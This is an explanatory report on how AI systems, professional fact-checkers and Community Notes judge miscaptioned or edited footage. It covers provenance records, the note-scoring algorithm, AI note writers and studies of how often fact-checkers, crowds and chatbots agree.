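Even a model that uses the image properly may not have enough information to tell whether a caption is true. *MultiCaption* (Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) gives the example of an Italian Navy photograph of a migrant boat sinking off Libya in May 2016, which people reposted in 2023 as a picture of a disaster off Greece. The picture shows an overcrowded boat and both captions describe one, so the picture alone can't establish which caption is right.

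*MultiCaption* avoids this problem by giving the model two statements about the same image or video and asking whether both could be true. It has 11,088 pairs in 64 languages, based on claims that professional fact-checkers investigated. Frade and colleagues removed statements that simply deny the other one, such as "this image is not from France", because a model could spot those without understanding the dispute. Their task tests the comparison well, but someone must already have found the true context. EVID-Bench also tests the search, but on far fewer examples.

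### Edit records and image histories

A file that came with a reliable history would make much of this searching unnecessary. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for such histories. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record to the file. The record can name the device or software, list edits and identify the files used to make the finished version. It also contains a code calculated from the file's contents, which stops matching if someone changes the file without updating the record.

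A detailed editing record for the *Panorama* episode could have identified the original recording of the speech and shown that an editor had cut it, so a checker would have known where to look. But the record for a fair excerpt on the evening news could have had the same entries, because these records list what an editor did, not what viewers will conclude from it.

A caption on a social media post isn't part of the file, so the file's signed record can be valid even when the caption is false. If the camera recorded the place and date, a checker could compare them with the caption. The signature shows who vouched for those details, but a camera set to the wrong date can sign the wrong date.

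Many clips have no record. Older footage predates the standard, platforms often strip the data from uploads, and anyone can make a new file by recording a screen. An AI system should draw no conclusion from a missing record. It also shouldn't treat a valid record as proof that a clip is fair, or a recorded edit as proof that it isn't.

Image-history tools search for earlier copies instead. Google's "About this image" can show roughly when Google first found a picture. In July 2025 Google announced Backstory, an experimental tool meant to report whether an image was AI-generated, how it had been used online before and whether it had been altered. An early date can disprove a caption, because a photograph published in 2016 can't show a shipwreck in 2023, even if nobody knows who took it. A late date proves much less, because an old photograph may have reached the web only recently.

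These tools work less well for video. Yu and colleagues submitted 16 frames from each clip to Google Lens, an image search tool, and checked the top ten results for each frame. They found the original for 26% of the clips. GPT-5.5 found it for 60% using text searches, checking at most six videos per clip. Search engines index titles and thumbnails, but few frames from the middle of a video. The two methods can complement each other, especially when a clip contains no names or readable signs.

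AI summaries of image search results can also be wrong. PA News' *Fact check* reported that Full Fact ran screenshots through Google Lens from misleading videos it had already checked. Some of the AI overviews above the results gave false information about the images, including images linked to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. A system should open the matching pages and check their dates instead of relying on the summary.

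### Chatbots before and after a fact-check

Judging footage is easier for chatbots when someone else has already compared it with the original. Full Fact's August 2026 trial of five models gives some idea of how much they depend on this. Full Fact's reporters asked the models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and asked again once the article was online.

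The second answers were often better. Grok and one Gemini model had mistaken a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for an election victory celebration, and both corrected themselves after the article appeared. Some answers on other topics cited Full Fact's work as the reason for the change.

The models sometimes made errors even after a fact check had been published. Four of the five misidentified a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 as footage of another march in May 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the error after the check was published. Grok corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but added the false claim that he wasn't the mayor. Full Fact recorded six major errors in the second round, five of which were repeats.

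The trial doesn't measure the effect of publication precisely, because other outlets may have covered the same claims in the meantime and chatbots sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which put 22 text questions to chatbots every day, found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases. Asking each question several times before and after publication would help separate the article's effect from chance.

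Other tests suggest that existing fact-checks make a large difference. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best macro F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when models received relevant summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The test covered written claims, not footage, and the summaries came from people who had already investigated the claims. It shows that models can use a good answer when they have one, which is easier than tracing an unfamiliar clip.

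This may be why chatbots look better in some tests than in others. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, based the questions on false narratives they had already identified. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own answer was available, which is closer to what happens when someone sees a new clip during a crisis.

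A developer should therefore report accuracy separately for clips that have a published fact-check and clips that don't. Searching for an existing fact-check is still a sensible first step, since it is quick and draws on human work. The system then has to confirm that the fact-check covers the same footage and claim. A fact-check of an old fire video posted as footage of Tel Aviv doesn't establish whether someone has also cut the video, and a new caption may make a different false claim about it.

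### When nobody can find the full record

When every search fails, the system should separate what it has established from what it hasn't, and avoid filling the gap with the most likely story. Grok made this mistake when it said the photographs from Gaza were from Yemen. Failing to find an original is also not evidence that footage is AI-generated, because a genuine phone video may have only one copy.

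Even if an AI system can't find the original footage, it may find evidence that settles part of the question. A copy uploaded before the date in the caption can show that the date is wrong, even if it doesn't reveal who filmed the clip. Footage from a second camera can show what happened just before the clip began, and a dated transcript can supply a missing sentence even if no video of it survives. The system can report any of these findings without judging what remains unsettled.

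The likely reason for a failed search depends on the event. Dozens of cameras record a presidential speech, so if the system can't find a full version, it probably used the wrong search terms and should try others. For a fight outside a bar, there may be no other footage. In either case, the system should save its queries and the videos it rejected so that a person can continue the search, or the system can repeat it a few days later, when witnesses and reporters may have posted more.

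Suppose the system has only the clip of the minister saying "I support this scheme" and can't find a longer recording. It can say that the clip ends after those four words, that it looked for the rest of the speech and didn't find it, and that it doesn't know whether the minister added a condition. It shouldn't say that the minister supports the scheme unconditionally, or that someone has removed a condition.

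## Verdict, context note or no ruling

An AI system that has compared a clip with the full record still has to decide how much of its findings to include in the ruling. The first three rulings below could all follow from the same findings about the *Panorama* splice. The fourth is the ruling a system would write if its search had failed.

| Form | Example | What the system commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
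| One-word label | "Misleading." | The clip leads viewers to a false conclusion, and the difference matters. Readers have to guess what the conclusion is. |
| Description of the cut | "This clip joins remarks that Trump made about 55 minutes apart." | The clip has a join, and the gap is about that long. |
| Context note with a link | "Trump did not tell the crowd in one statement to walk to the Capitol and fight. He made these remarks about 55 minutes apart, and in between he called for a peaceful march. Full speech: [link]." | The description is correct, the clip implies that particular false claim, the call for peace is relevant, and the linked recording confirms it all. |
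| Insufficient evidence | "I could not find a full recording of this speech, so I can't tell whether the clip changes its meaning." | The system searched and found nothing that would settle the question. |

The label is a large claim that readers have no way to check. Someone who disagrees can't tell whether to dispute the edit, the implied claim or its importance. The description is much harder to get wrong, but a similar sentence would be true of many fair news reports, which also join remarks from different parts of a speech. Some readers will take any mention of a cut as an accusation, and others won't see why it matters.

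The note is the most useful of the four and gives critics the most to argue with. A defender of the BBC could ask why it includes the call for peace but not the end of the speech, where Trump mentions the walk again. The fourth ruling could be an honest report of a failed search, but it would still be a poor one for this clip, because full recordings of the speech are easy to find.

### What a label sets off on Meta's services

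Outside the United States, a fact-checker's rating can also change how many people see a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. According to *How fact-checking works*, Meta dramatically reduces the distribution of posts rated False or Altered, and makes a smaller reduction for those rated Partly False. Pages and accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content can also temporarily lose reach, advertising and income.

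A Missing Context rating has milder effects. Meta generally labels these posts without limiting their distribution, but it doesn't recommend them to users or accept them as ads. Meta acknowledges that withholding recommendations "significantly reduces the number of people who see" a post.

Two fact-checkers who agreed on every cut and timestamp in the *Panorama* splice could still rate it differently, one choosing Altered and the other Missing Context, and only Altered would sharply reduce the post's reach. A fact-checker who considers that penalty excessive has a reason to choose Missing Context even when the clip meets the definition of Altered. A model trained on these ratings may learn fact-checkers' views of the penalty as well as their views of the clip.

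The High-Risk label is meant to inform viewers, and demotion is a separate step. The Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* explains that Meta temporarily lowered the Serbian protest video in the feeds of users outside the United States after its automated systems flagged the post as possible misinformation. Meta never applied the label, and fact-checkers never reviewed the post because their queue was too long. So even without a ruling, the post lost some reach because of an automated prediction, while viewers still didn't learn where the crowd was.

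Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* says that people in the United States no longer see fact-checkers' labels on Meta's services, but may see community notes instead. Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, limits each note to 500 characters, requires a link to a source, and says a note won't affect who sees the post. Politicians' posts can receive notes, although their speech is exempt from Meta's fact-checking. If this system had existed in Britain in 2019, contributors could have added a note to the Conservative Party's own copy of the Starmer video, which Full Fact was not allowed to rate.

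Meta also asks contributors whether a note should appear on identical or nearly identical posts. This is sensible for footage stripped of context, because a note correcting a false location would be wrong on a copy that gives the correct location.

### How Community Notes selects a note

On X, where the system began, contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. The algorithm instead tries to separate how helpful a note is from how well it suits the raters' viewpoints. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the formula it uses to predict how user *u* will rate note *n*:

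predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, is inferred by the algorithm from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones. The note's viewpoint, f_n, represents which side it appeals to. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, is what remains after accounting for these other terms, and X shows the note if this score is high enough.

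The algorithm chooses values that make the following total as small as possible, adding up the errors over all ratings:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms penalize large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high score only when viewpoint can't account for its good ratings.

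Suppose four people rate two notes on the *Panorama* clip. Three have a viewpoint of −1 and one has a viewpoint of +1. To keep the arithmetic short, let μ be 0.4, assume nobody is unusually generous, and ignore the penalties.

| Note | Ratings from the three at −1 | Rating from the one at +1 | Average rating | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These remarks came 55 minutes apart." | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
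| "The edit is fair because Trump incited the attack." | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.10 |

Both notes have the same average rating. For the second, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 1 for the three raters on the left and 0.4 + 0.10 − 0.50 = 0 for the one on the right. Viewpoint explains nearly all of the second note's ratings, so its score is low. The first note has some support on both sides and scores more than four times as high.

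The real algorithm uses millions of ratings to estimate the values for raters and notes together. Its penalties also keep the scores of notes that few people have rated low, which puts late notes at a disadvantage.

This method favours notes that stick to facts both sides accept, which suits a dispute over an edit. But the score measures agreement about helpfulness, so an accurate note will fail if one side dislikes it enough. Raters also don't reliably reward careful wording. *Truth with a Twist* (Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva, 2026) used a classifier to detect 23 persuasion techniques in Community Notes. Notes that misrepresented the post they were correcting got slightly lower ratings, while notes that exaggerated consequences tended to get higher ones.

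### Notes that arrive late or disappear

Most proposed notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024, and X had shown only 10% of them. Of those, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared.

Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts, while notes on posts with media had about 26% lower odds. A misleading political clip belongs to both groups. The study didn't report separate results for edited video.

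Chuai and colleagues attribute many of the disappearances to how people rate a note once it is public. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% when a note appeared. Raters whose past votes resembled the note writer's became more favourable, while those with opposing records became less so. When the researchers removed the opposing group's later ratings and reran the algorithm, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

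The researchers conclude that polarised voting, more than poor quality, makes notes disappear. The rerun supports the claim about polarised voting better than the comparison with quality, because the researchers didn't check the vanished notes for accuracy, and some may have deserved to disappear.

Some of the voting is organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its helpful status about a day after a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote it down. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and another.

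*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has already happened, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never show one. The absence of a note on a clip therefore doesn't mean that contributors checked it and found it fair.

### AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, published in June 2025, proposed letting AI systems write notes while only humans rated them. X adopted this approach and admitted its first AI writer that September. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes that the public saw each day, according to Tow Center findings reported in Columbia Journalism Review.

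By June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of these notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues built it at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok chatbot, and describe how it works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

One model first predicts which posts could earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and either draft notes or decline to, and other models reject weak drafts. A final model tracks the ratings and withdraws notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

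Over 28 days, the system took 116,599 posts from its broadest feed, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those posts, 946 ended up with one of its notes shown publicly. Humans make the final decision, but only after models select which posts get a draft and which drafts people see.

One of the checks applies to drafts that claim a video is out of context. A model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited page, which must show exactly the same footage. A draft that fails the first comparison must pass three more. This should catch notes that cite footage of a different fire or march. Because the check uses still frames, it would help less with an edited speech such as *Panorama*'s.

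Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters rated the AI notes higher on average, and the advantage was largest among neutral raters. It was smaller for posts with video than for text alone. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X's rules made AI writers wait until users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

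Raters also called the AI notes unnecessary more often than the human notes. On posts with both kinds of note, an average of 36.6% of critical ratings of the AI notes included this complaint, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer often took jokes and opinions literally. A model that does this might correct an obviously comic montage of a politician's pauses.

The writer declined 29% of the posts it retrieved because people were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Users of X saw no note in either case, though the two findings are very different. A chatbot can and should tell the user which one it means.

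X has also tried combining human and AI authorship in Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, where Grok drafts a note and contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that the suggestions made notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Even so, these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

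Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, has criticized the reliance on AI. It argues that a tiny group of people who run bots now has power over the notes, and that the bots' technical setup determines which languages and topics they cover. X's Keith Coleman replied that people clearly value the AI notes. The ratings support him, but they can't show whether the bots are missing clips that nobody else will check.

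### The argument for deciding less

Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, argue that automated fact-checkers shouldn't simply take in a claim and return a verdict. They base this on a study in which five clinicians judged health claims from Reddit, using summaries of ten clinical trials for each claim. They met during each round to discuss their disagreements and refine the instructions.

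In the final round, all five judged the same five claims from the same evidence. Their agreement on the overall label had a kappa of only 0.124, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

That figure understates how much the clinicians agreed. They were unanimous on three of the five claims, each time choosing "No Relevant Abstracts", meaning that none of the trials addressed the claim. Because 20 of the 25 judgements used that label, two people picking labels at random in the same proportions would both choose it 64% of the time. Kappa heavily discounts agreement that chance could so easily produce. With only five claims, it is also a very rough estimate.

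The clinicians disagreed partly because they interpreted vague claims differently, such as one that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". They also had different standards for how serious an error was. One expert might consider it a small exaggeration to recommend pineapple juice as a quick cure for sinus trouble, while another might consider it a dangerous falsehood. In discussion, the clinicians often accepted each other's explanations but still disagreed about the label.

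Joseph and colleagues want systems to ask people what they mean, explain the evidence from more than one expert perspective, and abstain when there is no evidence. With a clip, a chatbot could ask whether the user wants to know if Trump spoke the words or if he was responsible for the attack. Someone writing a note under a post can't ask readers what they mean, so they have to choose which question to answer.

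The argument about severity applies well to edited footage, as the choice between Altered and Missing Context for the *Panorama* splice shows, but the argument about missing evidence applies less well. Many of the Reddit claims had no relevant trial, whereas a full recording can settle what someone said.

Another serious objection to withholding the verdict is that the false impression may survive. Someone who reads only that two remarks came 55 minutes apart could still believe that Trump told the crowd to march and fight, and that the BBC had only shortened the instruction. A careful description would then protect the system from criticism without helping the viewer.

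Experiments don't yet settle whether AI systems should give a verdict, a context note or no ruling. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva cite a 2024 study in which people trusted notes that explained why a post was misleading more than they trusted bare "false information" labels. This favours explanation over a bare label, but the notes also contained a verdict, so the result doesn't show that a description alone would work. People may also trust a correction without changing their minds.

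Other research, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but people can stop sharing a clip and still believe it. A better experiment would be to show viewers the *Panorama* clip with a label, a description or a full note, and then ask them what Trump told the crowd.

Until someone tests this, the safest ruling is a narrow verdict followed by the fact that supports it. For example, the system can say "Trump did not say this in one statement" and then cite the 55-minute gap, so viewers know which belief to drop and why. It doesn't have to grade how severe the edit is or decide who caused the attack. If a platform requires a label, the system can add one afterwards and explain why it chose that label.

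### What AI companies tell their models about politics

AI companies' published guidance on politics affects what their chatbots will say about a disputed clip. Anthropic wants its model Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to lean towards balanced information on political questions, and to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude's standing instructions included using neutral terminology and describing opposing views well enough to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies mostly on the model's judgement and sets few fixed rules.

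OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that the 2025 version has a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI ranks its own instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Many of the guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override.

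The Community Writer's prompts are the published Grok instructions closest to this task. Under them, the model is meant to consider whether a post is misleading and whether the error is substantive enough for readers to value a note, and to write notes that are convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. Considering whether the error is substantive is close to the last step of the test for misleading edits, which is whether the difference matters. But the prompts are for writing notes, and Grok may answer a user's question about the same clip quite differently.

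Accuracy and balance can conflict when a model assesses a clip like *Panorama*'s. A model that treated the clip purely as a political controversy might report that the White House calls it bogus and others defend it, but never mention the 55-minute gap, which would make the answer balanced but nearly useless. The model should state the timing plainly and set out the main positions only on Trump's responsibility for the attack. Neutral wording also helps, so "joined" is a better description of the edit than "doctored", which suggests fakery, or "condensed", which excuses it.

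A user who asks whether a clip is misleading is asking for a judgement, so a rule against unsolicited opinions is no reason for the model to withhold one.

Developers can change the defaults, so two products built on the same model may give different rulings on the same clip. The developer of a news app could instruct the model to write a full note with a link, while the developer of a moderation service could instruct it to answer in one word. Anyone comparing the rulings needs to know the developers' instructions as well as which model each product used.

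## How far fact-checkers, crowds and models agree

Researchers usually test an AI system's rulings against those of professional fact-checkers. But fact-checkers often disagree with one another, so a model's ruling can match one fact-checker's and contradict another's. Most of the research concerns written claims and news articles, so it is only a rough guide to how well people or models would judge edited footage.

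### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer, looks high whenever one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two judges each call 20% of clips misleading and agree on 84% of all clips. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both say "misleading" on 4% of clips (0.2 × 0.2) and "not misleading" on 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% by chance.

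Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Kappa can also be negative, which means the judges agreed less often than chance would predict. Out of 100 clips, these two judges would both flag 12, both pass 72 and split on 16. At least one of them would flag 28 clips, and both would flag fewer than half of those.

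If each judge had called half the clips misleading, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the judges used each answer about equally often. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more judges, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Some studies instead report a correlation, which shows whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. Scores can correlate perfectly even if one judge is always harsher, so a high correlation doesn't mean the judges would choose the same label.

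### Professional fact-checkers

In a 2018 study, Chloe Lim manually identified statements by 2016 US presidential candidates that both PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker had rated. She found 77 identical or nearly identical claims, according to The Patriot Post (2024), an opinion site that cites the study as evidence that fact-checking is subjective. The outlets gave 49 of them the same rating on a five-point scale (kappa = 0.47). Poynter (2017), writing about an early version of the study, called rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method" and noted that editors' standards may drift over time.

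Lim had to rely on whatever both outlets had chosen to check. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Each fact-checker researched every article and labelled it true, misleading, false or impossible to determine. All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38.

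Those figures mean that two fact-checkers agreed on about 63% of articles on average, almost the same as in Lim's study. The kappa is lower because chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, compared with 31% in Lim's study. The fact-checkers also scored accuracy on a numerical scale, and their scores correlated less strongly on political articles (0.56) than on others (0.69).

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tuned software on Lim's hand-matched pairs, used it to match claims with similar wording, and found that 749 of Snopes' 11,639 claims had a counterpart at PolitiFact. The two sites rated 521 of these (69.6%) identically. The researchers then read the other 228.

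| Reason for the different ratings | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating systems | 98 | Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as "Miscaptioned" |
| Different focus | 59 | Snopes rated a claim that Congress had voted itself a 21% pay rise False. PolitiFact chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had grown |
| Different claims | 57 | One site checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, the other whether only one person died that day |
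| Different timing | 13 | Snopes called a claim about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine Unproven. Three days later PolitiFact called it False |
| Conflicting conclusions | 1 | The sites interpreted the word "anyone" differently in a column by the politician Ben Carson |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the sites truly conflicted only once in 749 cases. That is reasonable if a conflict means that one site calls true what the other calls false. But it leaves out the 59 differences in focus, and disputes over edited footage are often of that kind. For example, both sites knew that lawmakers' salaries hadn't changed, but they disagreed about how much the office budgets should count.

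The 69.6% agreement rate could also be too high or too low. Removing the 57 mismatched claims would raise it to about 75%. However, the researchers looked for mismatches only among pairs with different ratings. Both sites rate most of the claims they check as false, so some of the agreements could be unrelated false claims that the software paired by mistake.

### Why the middle ratings divide judges

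According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Lim's study, PolitiFact and The Washington Post agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on the ambiguous middle of the scale. Of these studies, only Lim's offers direct evidence on this point from professional fact-checkers, and its sample of 77 claims is small.

Chatbots show a similar pattern. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault and colleagues) studied X users' requests for fact-checks from Grok and from Perplexity, an AI search service that also replied to posts on X. The two agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and one said true and the other false on only 13.6%. On the remaining third, at least one of them gave an answer in between.

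Even classifying someone else's verdict is harder when the verdict is mixed. For *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026), two people sorted 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. They agreed on 84%, with a kappa of 0.76. When both chose either true or false, they agreed on 99%. They disagreed almost entirely about whether a reply counted as mixed.

Strict and lenient judges will both reject a plainly false claim, but a small difference in strictness can move a half-true claim to the rating above or below. Most misleading edits fall in this middle range because the words and pictures are real, so judges have to decide how much the arrangement counts against the footage.

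Agreement also depends on how many labels the rating scale has. In the PolitiFact test that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center described, 15 models chose among six labels for each of more than 6,000 claims. A model that answered "False" when PolitiFact had said "Pants on Fire" was marked wrong, although both labels reject the claim. Such near misses may explain part of the models' low scores when they worked without evidence.

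### Experts and an AI judge

A simpler scale doesn't guarantee agreement. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience rate factual claims from chatbots' answers about the news. The specialists were to mark a claim false if evidence clearly contradicted it and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous. Agreement was low on a test set of about 300 claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39.

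The specialists also recorded their reasoning, which showed that they mostly agreed about the evidence but differed over how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they add up to "most".

The same project got much higher agreement on questions that sound more subjective. Alpha was 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.83 on what type of source it cited. Senior experts had written a flowchart for judging neutrality, with rules for each type of question. Refining the instructions for source types raised alpha from 0.74 to 0.82 on the set used to develop them. Detailed instructions probably help, though they can also make judges agree on a bad rule.

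Wilde and colleagues then compared an AI judge, built from two GPT models with web access, with the experts' final labels. Judging by the averages they report, experts agreed with about 90% of its "true" verdicts but only about half of its "false" ones. The judge rejected about three-quarters of the false claims, but also about a quarter of the true ones.

A larger share of such a judge's rejections would contradict the experts on ordinary material, because the researchers deliberately included more false claims than usual. If only 5% of claims were false and the error rates stayed the same, that share would be about seven in eight.

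Some of those rejections may have been right. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was correct, or the claim was ambiguous and had an identifiable flaw. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The review suggests that the AI judge was often stricter than the experts rather than simply wrong, but it did not cover claims that the AI judge accepted and the experts rejected.

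With edited footage, a model that treated any imprecision as falsehood would flag many benign edits.

### Whether a change happened and whether it was fair

*NewsBench* was about whether claims were true. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) studied whether a new version of an event distorts the original, which is closer to judging an edit. They had three AI models rewrite about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim or a neighbour. The two models that hadn't written a given rewrite checked it for distortions, such as turning "the army burned the village" into "the village burned", and judged whether the narrator's perspective justified each change.

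The three researchers then relabelled 50 cases on which the model judges had disagreed, without seeing the models' verdicts or each other's labels.

| What the models disagreed about | Cases | Cases where all three people agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a distortion had occurred | 32 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Whether the distortion was justified | 18 | 2 | −0.07 |

In the 18 cases about justification, one researcher called 15 of the changes justified, while another called two justified and 12 unjustified. Park and colleagues conclude that people can largely agree on whether a distortion happened but not on whether it was acceptable.

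The numbers are too small to support that firmly. The 50 cases were chosen to be the hardest, so the kappas don't show how often people would agree on a typical rewrite. The researchers could also choose a third option, "no distortion", and one of them did for eight of the 18 cases about justification. Some of the disagreement there was still about whether anything had been distorted.

The study also shows why checking individual statements isn't enough. Of 1,445 stories about events such as crimes and disasters, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the source article. In 34.0% of these, at least one model judge found an unjustified change to who was responsible for what. Both judges found such a change in only 27 of them, or about 5%. A cut that removes the person responsible for an act would be similarly hard to catch, because everything left in the clip would be accurate.

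### What crowds add

Large groups of ordinary people can give ratings close to those of professional fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues showed Americans only the headline and opening of each article and averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups. With 22 raters who also saw the publisher's name, the group's average correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, compared with 0.62 among the fact-checkers themselves.

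This comparison favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them and so easier to match. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) used a fairer test, comparing both crowds and panels of journalists with a single journalist who was not on the panel. Raters scored 368 articles from 1 to 7 for how misleading they were, which is closer to the question about edited footage than whether an article is true.

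Even a group of 54 raters who only read the articles predicted a journalist's rating less well than two other journalists did. When raters first had to search for evidence and submit a link, about 15 of them did as well as three journalists, and liberal and conservative raters agreed more. More people dropped out of the version that required searching, so those who stayed may have been more careful to begin with.

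A third group reviewed links that earlier raters had found. These raters agreed with one another more than those who searched for themselves did, but larger panels of them matched the journalists less well. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led people to make the same mistakes. Similarly, two chatbots that read the same inaccurate transcript of Trump's speech might agree about the order of his remarks and both be wrong.

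Crowds are also less accurate on articles that professional fact-checkers disagree about. In Allen and colleagues' study, a group of raters scored a true article above one that wasn't true in 90 to 92% of comparisons when the three fact-checkers had been unanimous, but in only 74 to 78% when they had disagreed. A larger crowd is therefore unlikely to settle a dispute over a borderline edit.

### Grok, Community Notes and professionals

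X users sent Grok and Perplexity more than 1.5 million requests for fact-checks in English between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's public replies agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through its developer interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often, and the difference from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another was not statistically significant.

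A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, covers 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). It still gave a different verdict from a fact-checker about two times in five. All these figures are raw agreement, so some of the agreement is due to chance.

Wack and Warren's study compares how often different systems find something true. They collected a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok questions such as "is this true?"

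| System | What it ruled on | Share judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Posts that users asked it to check, leaving out mixed and declined answers | 51.4% |
| Community Notes | The notes that contributors chose to write on the same posts | 27.3% |
| Professional fact-checkers | Claims that 39 organisations chose to check between 1995 and 2025 | 8.0% |

Grok and the professional fact-checkers could agree on every post and still differ this much in the share they rate true, because they check different sets of posts. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that Grok is more lenient. Suppose users ask Grok about 1,000 posts, half of them true, and it judges all of them correctly. A fact-checking organisation has time to check only 50 of them, chooses mostly posts that look false, and correctly rates 46 false and four true. Grok would then have rated 50% of its posts true, and the organisation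 8%.

Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that seem both doubtful and important. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, much as Grok answers users, and rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true. Community Notes contributors also choose what to write about, and they have little reason to write that a post is accurate because X never displays such notes publicly.

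Part of the gap arises because Wack and Warren left out Grok's mixed answers but included the professionals' partly true and misleading ratings. With every answer included, Grok's share falls to 40.0%. Users also asked only about posts they had some reason to question, so the 51.4% figure doesn't mean that about half of all posts on X are true.

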